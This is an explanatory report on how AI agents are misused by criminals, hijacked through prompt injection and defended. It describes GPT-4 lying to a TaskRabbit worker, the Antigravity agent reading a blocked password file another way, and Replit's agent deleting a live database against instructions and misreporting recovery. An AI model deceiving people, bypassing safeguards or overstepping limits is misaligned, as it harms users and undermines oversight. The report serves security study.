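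The tester then tried to order one. The supplier would not accept a home address and asked for a university or laboratory, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home anyway. OpenAI could not tell why. The supplier may have known that the tester worked with a university, or somebody may have mishandled the package. One order for a harmless compound is weak evidence of how suppliers treat controlled ones, and the tester had a real academic affiliation, which most criminals would have to fake. The model reduced the skill and time the tester needed, but the tester still supplied the money and the affiliation.

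The same system card calls information only one "ingredient" in the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Anyone building such a weapon also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing requirements make hard to get. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but its longer answers were often vague or wrong.

Gaulkin (2023) asked specialists about this in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. Lauren Kahn, who had tested the model for about ten hours, did not find it very frightening by itself but thought the question would need revisiting if it were connected to other systems. John Burden of the University of Cambridge doubted that research was the main obstacle for a would-be attacker. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation expert, worried that a connection to the internet could produce "live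 shopping lists for weapons". All three placed most of the danger outside the text itself, which fits the table above.

The text-only model of 2023 added little to what hackers could already do. OpenAI's outside experts found that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at finding a way into a network or moving around in one, and that it was poor at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It did write convincing deceptive emails when a tester supplied background on the target.

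In a test of whether it could sustain itself, GPT-4 also recruited a human helper. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The job was trivial, but the worker solved the puzzle without knowing that they were helping a bot.

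### Extortion and espionage in 2025

By the summer of 2025, criminals were using agents against real victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid between $75,000 and a little over $500,000 in Bitcoin.

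Claude searched for vulnerable systems, worked inside the victims' networks, chose which data to take, and read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could afford. It then wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied standing instructions, a false story about authorised security testing, and general direction. Anthropic did not say what percentage of the work Claude did. When some early attempts to hide the malicious software from antivirus programs failed, Claude suggested others. Anthropic listed the ransom demands but no payments, so the criminal's income is unknown.

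Two other cases in the same report relied much less on an agent. One seller with few technical skills used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies to raise money for their government. Anthropic thought the workers could not do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. Both schemes seem to have depended mainly on code and text, which a chatbot without tools can supply. People who were willing to do the rest themselves therefore already needed much less skill than before.

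In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it linked to the Chinese state had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated from the number and speed of Claude's requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

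People chose the targets, deceived the model about the purpose of the work, and approved the main steps: moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to keep. In one sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

The 80 to 90% figure measures effort, not contribution to the campaign's success. The human operators made nearly every decision that a spy agency would care about in the remaining time. They also had to check the model's results, because it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the roughly 30 targets are not among the confirmed break-ins, though nobody knows how many a human team would have breached in the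 same time.

### The cases of 2026

Amazon reported the year's first large case in February. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks. The firewalls' owners had left the controls open to the internet with weak passwords, and Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the criminal had exploited flaws in the firewalls. The attack depended more on trying many firewalls than on skill. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* adds that Amazon thought the attacker was one person or a small group with limited technical ability and no state resources.

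In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case the company had seen of criminals with an attack program, probably developed with AI, for an undisclosed software flaw. They planned to use the program widely, but Google found the flaw first and may have prevented the attack. The criminals' mistakes in using the program probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). In this case AI supplied the code, and the people who had to use it were the weak point.

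The broadest evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its hacking cases give a sense of the range:

| Attacker | Targets and results | What people still did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; email from at least eight | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions | Security products caught some of the malware, until agents rebuilt it |
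| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data on about 200 customers of one software company, among many other thefts | Set broad goals, extorted victims and sold data | One operator carelessly exposed their own servers |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Built the system and took over during some break-ins | Anthropic details successful thefts or break-ins at only three |
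| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, with access to at least 14 | Picked the targets and published stolen data | Up to 28 targets kept the attacker out |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier thefts | Set the limits of each attack | Never reached the unreleased Claude model that was the goal |

Anthropic's estimates of the AI's share of the work are less precise here than in November. In one ShinyHunters theft, agents did nearly all the work, collecting login credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Another break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist's agents also helped build a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement, and the activist filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.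 Anthropic thought each of the larger campaigns would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier.

The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen access keys for AI services. Several other attackers did the same, and one used a victim's key for about three weeks. The extortionist got some keys by hijacking an AI company's own automated system. Stolen keys meet the need for money listed in the table, which a tutorial could not do, because the victims pay for the AI's work as well as suffering from it.

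Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical. It also found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Both findings count against the idea that more autonomy means more harm.

### Replacing the accomplices

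Fraud has always needed a lot of staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and for impersonating the police. These kinds of fraud are older than ChatGPT, and the group already had people to run them.

Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas on the apps of a dating-app company in China, talking to at least 25,000 people who had been told that everyone there was human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas, or roughly 169,000 a day, and the company's software sent them without anyone reading them first. If each employee wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day, the company would have needed about 350 employees working every day to write that many.

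The operation had replaced most of its staff with agents, but it still hired people to do what the agents couldn't. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, paid by the message or the call, who appeared on live video and followed users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers to tap.

Claude was a poor safeguard against its own misuse. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so the fraud was hard to see in any one conversation. In a few conversations, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. It did better when the request was openly malicious. It refused nine of ten such requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into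 smaller pieces. A model that sees one piece of a crime at a time may miss what a human accomplice would usually notice over months of work, although the model may also refuse on the first day.

An agent can write and post articles for a wrongdoer, but that does not guarantee that people will read them. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles that Anthropic found attracted little attention from real readers.

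### Crimes that need more than a computer

The limits of what an agent can do for a wrongdoer are clearest in physical crimes. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance programs for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude why. Claude supplied skill and time, but the group needed its own hardware and a launch site. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

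The case of a Russian buyer of restricted goods is closer to the chemistry test. The buyer, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to find intermediaries in other countries and write requests for quotes that hid who the goods were for. Browser agents collected prices for about 40 items per contract and updated the office's records. Each request looked like ordinary business. The agent did the work of a purchasing clerk, which trade controls are supposed to make slow and awkward, but the buyer still needed suppliers willing to ship.

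In Anthropic's five biology cases, scientists used Claude to plan experiments, design molecules and write grant applications. Claude drafted one of the applications in about an hour. Anthropic did not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. None of the cases describes an agent that obtained dangerous material and carried out the laboratory work, so the "ingredients" argument of 2023 still partly holds for biology.

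### Did criminals already have all this?

Criminals had automated tools long before language models, and a sceptic who doubts that agents add much can find support in AI companies' own reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says OpenAI had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combined AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Even the espionage campaign of November 2025 relied overwhelmingly on free security software that anyone could download.

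Anthropic agrees that the attacks of 2026 were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new technique. The same report also describes attackers finding previously unknown flaws, and the group with the two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible ones in a single month. These findings are consistent because attackers can exploit a new flaw with a familiar technique, though the distinction may not reassure their victims.

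What changed, in Anthropic's view, is the cost. An attack is worth attempting if

pV − C > 0

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff and C the cost of the attempt. Take an attack with a 5% chance of earning $100,000. It brings in $5,000 on average, so a criminal who must pay $20,000 for skilled labour loses $15,000 per attempt. If an agent cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack earns $4,000 on average, although neither the technique nor the victim has changed. These numbers are invented, but they show how small organisations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time can become targets.

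Older automated tools also reduced the effort attacks required, but they worked best where many victims had the same weakness, and a person still had to understand each network after breaking in. Agents do much of that work. The objection is therefore right about techniques but much weaker about volume, which causes most of the harm in these cases.

### What the comparisons measure

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between people who used a chatbot and people who used an agent. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each one's risk from 0 to 100 based on who the user was, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Surprisingly, users who had only the chat interface scored about the same as those with coding agents or direct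 programming access, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This should lower anyone's confidence that tools by themselves make a criminal much more dangerous, but it does not settle the matter. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which leaves at most 170 or so for the other groups combined. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. A chat user can also copy commands into another program by hand, so "chat only" describes how the person reached Claude and may reveal little about how the attack ran.

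The tasks people gave the model mattered more. Most people wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software (67%). Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used the model to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. Those accounts averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, partly because the scoring gives extra weight to such activity. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the rise.

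The group behind the espionage campaign scored highest, with the full 100 points. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, but it stood out because it had built software that let agents link those techniques together and carry on by themselves. Handing the operation to an agent seems to matter more than having one, and few of the 832 attackers had done that.

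A controlled experiment would separate these effects better. OpenAI ran one for biological threats, with 50 experts and 50 students. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, and gave both groups the same tasks. This measures how much written answers help, but the experiment had no third group with an agent to measure how much the ability to act adds.

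For extortion, fraud and espionage, the threat reports contain no such comparison. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone does with AI than without it, but has to estimate it from operations that all used AI. Its statement that a campaign would once have needed a team is an expert judgement, probably a sound one, but it is not based on measurements of criminals working without AI. Anthropic also sees little of what happens after an account is closed, and it has a commercial interest in seeming vigilant.

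### How capable the models are now

The strongest models are now excellent at hacking. In 2023, GPT-4 struggled to turn a known flaw into an attack. By November 2025, Anthropic's tests showed models' hacking abilities doubling in six months. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, could find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic kept the model from the general public while it studied the model's abilities, and newer models of the same class have followed.

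None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved those models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's less powerful lines. The record of 2026 therefore probably understates what criminals could do with the more powerful models. The absence of those models from the reported cases is also some evidence that restricted access and stronger safeguards work, at least against the attackers Anthropic could see.

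Those safeguards apply only to Anthropic's own models. The company accuses seven Chinese AI developers of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and reports from its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous hacking skills even if the collected answers barely mention hacking. The model does not gain Claude's refusals along with those skills. But Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has reason to stress the danger.

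## Can text written by a stranger steer the agent?

The criminals in these cases ran their own agents, sometimes on stolen keys. A stranger can also try to steer an agent that someone else has already connected to a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. The attempt only requires putting text where the agent will read it.

Prompt injection works because instructions and tool results reach the model in the same stream of text. The surrounding software adds markers to show where each part came from, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a web page's. But the markers are only more text, and how reliably the model acts on them depends on its training. Willison (2025) says more bluntly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models will follow any instructions that reach them, whoever wrote them.

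*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Forging the markers was among the most successful techniques against both GPT and Claude models.

A developer can't simply tell the model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because users often want it to follow some. A user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the setup guide, and a user who asks it to deal with the landlord's email expects it to do at least part of what the landlord wants. Whether the model should treat a sentence as an instruction depends on what the user wants, which the model has to guess.

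An agent that guesses wrong acts on its mistake, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer, and the agent's owner may never find out. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text in a marketing message gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Anthropic adds that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

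### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" if it has authority and is tricked into using it for someone who has none. The name comes from a story that the programmer Norm Hardy published in 1988. On a shared computer, a compiler (a program that turns code into something the machine can run) had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

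That user had no right to access the billing file, and nobody stole a password. The compiler had that right for its own work, and its design did not distinguish its own permissions from those of the person giving the order.

An agent with a prompt injection in its inbox is in the same position as the compiler. Its request to the mail service carries a genuine login, so the service has no reason to reject it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, so they also have to verify whom the agent is acting for. The problem was manageable with the compiler because a programmer could pass the user's permissions along with the file name. It is harder with an agent because the owner's request and the stranger's text have already mixed inside the model by the time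 it requests a tool.

### Nine harmless tools

An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads content that a stranger could have written, and can send information out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and describes it as the most common way to lose data.

Suppose an assistant has nine tools. Four read private data: files, a calendar, bank statements and medical records. Three read outside text: a web search, a page reader and a feed of public bug reports. Two can send something, one by posting chat messages and the other by submitting web forms. A leak needs one tool from each group, so the number of dangerous triples is

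4 × 3 × 2 = 24

A user who checks each tool separately finds nothing wrong, since the calendar reader can't send anything and the web search contains no private data. Approving one more sending tool looks harmless, but it adds twelve routes, for a total of 36. Removing one private source from the original set still leaves 18 routes, and the count reaches zero only when a whole group of tools is removed.

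Real assistants are worse than this simple example, because one tool can belong to several groups. A mail account holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and sends replies. GitHub's MCP server had the same problem in 2025. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, look inside private code repositories, and publish proposed changes that exposed what it found there. Willison points out that an assistant can also send out stolen data without an obvious sending tool, by loading an image or offering the user a link with the data in the web address.

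Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last part of the trifecta to include changing a system as well as communicating with the outside. An attacker can delete a company's records or plant a flaw in its code without receiving anything. If deletion tools replace the two sending tools, and four systems that those tools can alter replace the four private sources, the arithmetic stays the same. The remedy has to differ, because blocking outgoing traffic can stop a leak but not a deletion.

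Even leaks are hard to block completely. Willison has collected a series of researchers' attacks on products whose makers had already restricted what could go out:

| Product | The restriction | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce AgentForce, September 2025 | Images could load only from trusted domains | One trusted domain had expired, and the researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | The browser could visit only listed domains | The default list included a service on which anyone can log incoming requests |
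| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic could go only to listed domains | The list included Anthropic's own service, so files could go to an attacker's Anthropic account |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | The agent could email only its own user without approval | Images in such an email could leak data when the user opened it |
| Claude's chat application, July 2026 | The model could not make up web addresses to visit | It could follow links on a page, and so spelled out the user's details one letter at a time |

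In the Antigravity case, the agent's file tools also blocked access to a protected file of passwords, so the agent read the file from the command line. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests when the user asked it to research the day's emails.

Researchers staged these attacks, so they don't show how often criminals succeed with similar ones. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. He has also predicted a disaster involving coding agents during 2026, though he hopes he is wrong.

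### What a plugin brings with it

The nine tools all did what their makers promised, but a plugin's developer is another possible attacker. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store a few months after the launch. Each came with two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model. ChatGPT added the model's description to the prompt once the user had switched the plugin on, before the user had asked for anything. A developer could therefore affect the whole conversation through text that most users never saw. Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin whose description changed how ChatGPT behaved even when the user's request had nothing to do with the plugin.

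Plugins could also affect each other. The model chose between them by reading their descriptions, so one plugin could draw requests away from another by copying its name or claiming its topic. The text one plugin returned could also influence how the model used the next. The store contained two pairs of plugins with identical code but different developers. Iqbal and colleagues could not tell whether anyone meant harm, and they stress that much of what they found may have come from bugs or poor design.

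A plugin ran on its developer's own server, so the developer could change what it did, or rewrite its description, after OpenAI had approved it. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but Iqbal and colleagues doubted that it fully enforced its rules. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may have been true of the platform itself, since users bore most of the risk.

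MCP kept the main features of this arrangement. Tool descriptions still enter the prompt, the operator of a remote server can still change them after a user has approved them, and text from many publishers can now end up in the same conversation. Willison objects that the protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A company can fix a hole in its own product, as Salesforce did, but no vendor designed the combination of tools that a user puts together, so there is no vendor to fix it. In September 2025, researchers tricked Notion's agent with invisible text in a PDF. The agent can also connect through MCP to GitHub, Gmail and Jira. Notion lets its users decide whether to connect these services, but Willison thinks they are unlikely to understand the threat.

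Agent skills may be even harder to police than tool descriptions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. People share skills through online marketplaces. An instruction hidden in a tool description is out of place, since the text should only describe the tool. But every honest skill contains instructions, so a filter that looks for them will flag honest skills too.

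Willison describes a similar problem with ordinary software packages. A package's setup notes could include a preparatory step that looks routine but runs a second, malicious package. A careful human developer might well follow the notes, and Willison is not sure how any automatic check in a coding agent could catch the malicious step.

### How often attacks succeed

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the kind of environment and the defences in place. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, varied widely with these conditions. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Willison (2026)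 reported that 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of a test agent running the same model all failed.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 25 attempts. The measured figure was still below 80% after 200, so the chances can't have been equal. Nearly all attempts fail in some scenarios, while a few are enough in others, so an attacker may gain more from finding a weak scenario than from persisting with a strong one.

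In the public competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers had an unusual advantage because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they couldn't adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation.

More capable models were not reliably safer, and which company had trained a model seemed to matter more. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from one of the weaker models worked on Opus 4.5. The 0.5% figure also depends on who is attacking. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. In that test, a single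 very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition since, and its benchmark changes as people invent new attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported in July that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September, the figure was 4.8%, with new attacks in the benchmark and some requests diverted to an older model.

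Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives some of the most detailed figures available. The last two columns show the share of attempts that succeeded and, where Anthropic gives it, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The benchmark row instead shows the chance that at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Without injection defences | With them |
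|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, known attacks | 1, then 15 | 0.1%, then 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

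The defences in the coding and computer rows are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browsing defences also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode. Fable 5.1 had the best result on the Gray Swan benchmark. The best model from another company let an attacker through within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most of the others did so between 24% and 53% of the time.

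The stronger coding attacker is a harsh test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it then attacked. Still, it succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios with the probes running, which suggests that the problem remains.

A separate safeguard, meant to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, made the agent easier for a stranger to hijack. It hands suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That happened to about 64% of the requests in this test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

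OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks in material the model received through tools succeeded 2.94 to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. Direct attempts by a user to override the model's instructions succeeded against the largest version only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, a model built to produce them, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks as a result. GPT-Red also produced the direct attacks behind the 0.05% figure, so attackers using other methods may succeed more often.

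A failed attack can do damage too. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended with the agent compromised, averaged across models that included some old and small ones. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its users' tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack.

Defenses are still clearly improving. As late as May 2026, VentureBeat reported, browser attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, testers from Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three newer Claude models in auto mode, and none worked. Willison, after years of warnings, would like more independent confirmation but accepts that the attacks have become much harder. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based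 prompt injection*.

### Taking one part away

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee protection. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily beat defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. They conclude that developers also need to limit what an agent can do once an attack has worked.

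The simplest such limit removes one part of the trifecta. Willison thinks the easiest part to remove is usually the ability to send data out, because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules that text can't override. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI's security chief said the mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and is meant for people at higher risk, which implies that the ordinary settings protect less well.

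Meta's Rule of Two turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. For an email assistant, the choices look like this:

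| What the assistant gives up | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with anything from a new customer or an unfamiliar address |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mailbox | Most of the reason for having it |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed, and replies to strangers without supervision |

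Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through. For example, it could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's internal systems.

The rule protects the agent's owner better than it protects everyone else. An agent with an empty browser and no private data can still submit forms on other people's websites, so a hijacker could use it to send spam. Meta says the rule does not cover spam or the agent's own mistakes. It also says a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

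### Keeping the stranger's text out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design, lets an agent keep all three parts but prevents outside text from determining which actions it takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design works and tests it on recent models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes.

1. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
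2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores each tool's result where the planning model can't see it.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the inputs came from and applies any rules the developer has set, such as a ban on sending private data to someone with no right to read it.

Hostile text in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step that emails the notes to somebody else. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Outside text can still influence which branch of the program runs, if the planning model wrote more than one. It can also supply a false value, such as an address that the program takes from the notes, so the checks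 in the last step matter.

CaMeL limits the agent by making it plan before it reads any tool output. The planning model must know the format of every tool's output in advance, and it can't change the plan after reading something surprising. An open-ended request to do whatever the landlord's email asks hardly fits this design, because the plan is supposed to come from the email. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to cope better with the restriction.

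Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on another benchmark, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised ones. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average, ranging from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to none against GPT-5.5. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the average to 0.2%. They caution that the benchmark's attacks may just be too weak to succeed against GPT-5.5, since attackers in larger competitions have broken every leading model tested.

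All of the remaining attacks succeeded through messages passed between agents. In one demonstration, a database agent fetched a list of job applicants that contained a hostile instruction. The text did not affect the coordinator's own plan, but the coordinator pasted a summary of it into a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it followed the stranger's instruction as a trusted order and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each of the three agents was secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source can be steered in this way if its agents can freely pass results into one another's instructions.

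One proposed defense gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and has the software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this defense, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The extra protection lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

A subscriber who connects a mailbox and a browser from a settings menu cannot build all of this into the product, as a developer can. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three parts at once. A user of the assistant with nine tools would have to give up both tools that send, all three that read outside text, or all four that read private data.

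## What do agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them?

Keeping a stranger's text out of an agent's plan doesn't make the plan a good one. An agent that reads only its owner's words can still destroy the owner's data, or somebody else's. Three causes are worth separating:

- The agent is mistaken about the state of the system.
- It reads a vague request too broadly.
- It pursues its task by means nobody authorised.

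Suppose a developer types, "The test server is nearly full, free up some space."

In the first case, the agent is connected to the live server that customers use, and it deletes customer records, believing they are test data. A chatbot can make the same mistake and give a developer a deletion command for the wrong machine, but the developer has to paste the command into a window that usually shows the machine's name. This check is far from perfect, since people deleted the wrong database long before language models existed, but an agent working alone doesn't have it.

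In the second case, the agent is working on the right server and deletes the largest files, one of which is the only backup. Nothing in the request ruled that out. A chatbot would put the backup on a list of files to delete, and the developer would cross it off.

In the third case, the server blocks the agent from deleting anything, so the agent searches the disk, finds an administrator's password in an old file and logs in with it. A chatbot can't search a disk or log in anywhere. If it suggested looking for somebody's password, the developer would read the suggestion before acting on it.

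The first two are accidents. The third is closer to what researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues something its operators did not intend.

### Two databases and an inbox

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are unusually well documented, mostly because the people who suffered them posted about it at once.

| | Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 | Cursor's coding agent, April 2026 |
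|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during a code freeze, and show every proposed change first | Suggest which emails to archive or delete, and wait for approval | Carry out a task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing |
| Permission it held | Changes to the live database | Control of a real mailbox | A token that opened everything in the company's hosting account |
| Loss | More than 1,200 records | Hundreds of emails | The live database and the backups stored with it |
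| Recovered? | Yes, by a rollback | No recovery reported | Yes, from the hosting provider's own backups |

In the Replit case, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was experimenting with building an application by describing what he wanted to the agent. Tom's Hardware reported that he found the live database gone on the ninth day. According to SFist (2025), the agent's directions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

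It is still unclear why the agent went ahead. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this, but a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. This agent had also made up data, and it told Lemkin he could not restore the database. Vanlightly, a software engineer, recounts that Lemkin ignored this, tried the rollback and got his data back.

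The agent made both kinds of error in the same incident. Its false statement about the rollback was a bad answer of the kind any chatbot can give, and Lemkin could test it. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data. But he learned of the deletion only after it had happened, so he had no chance to check it first.

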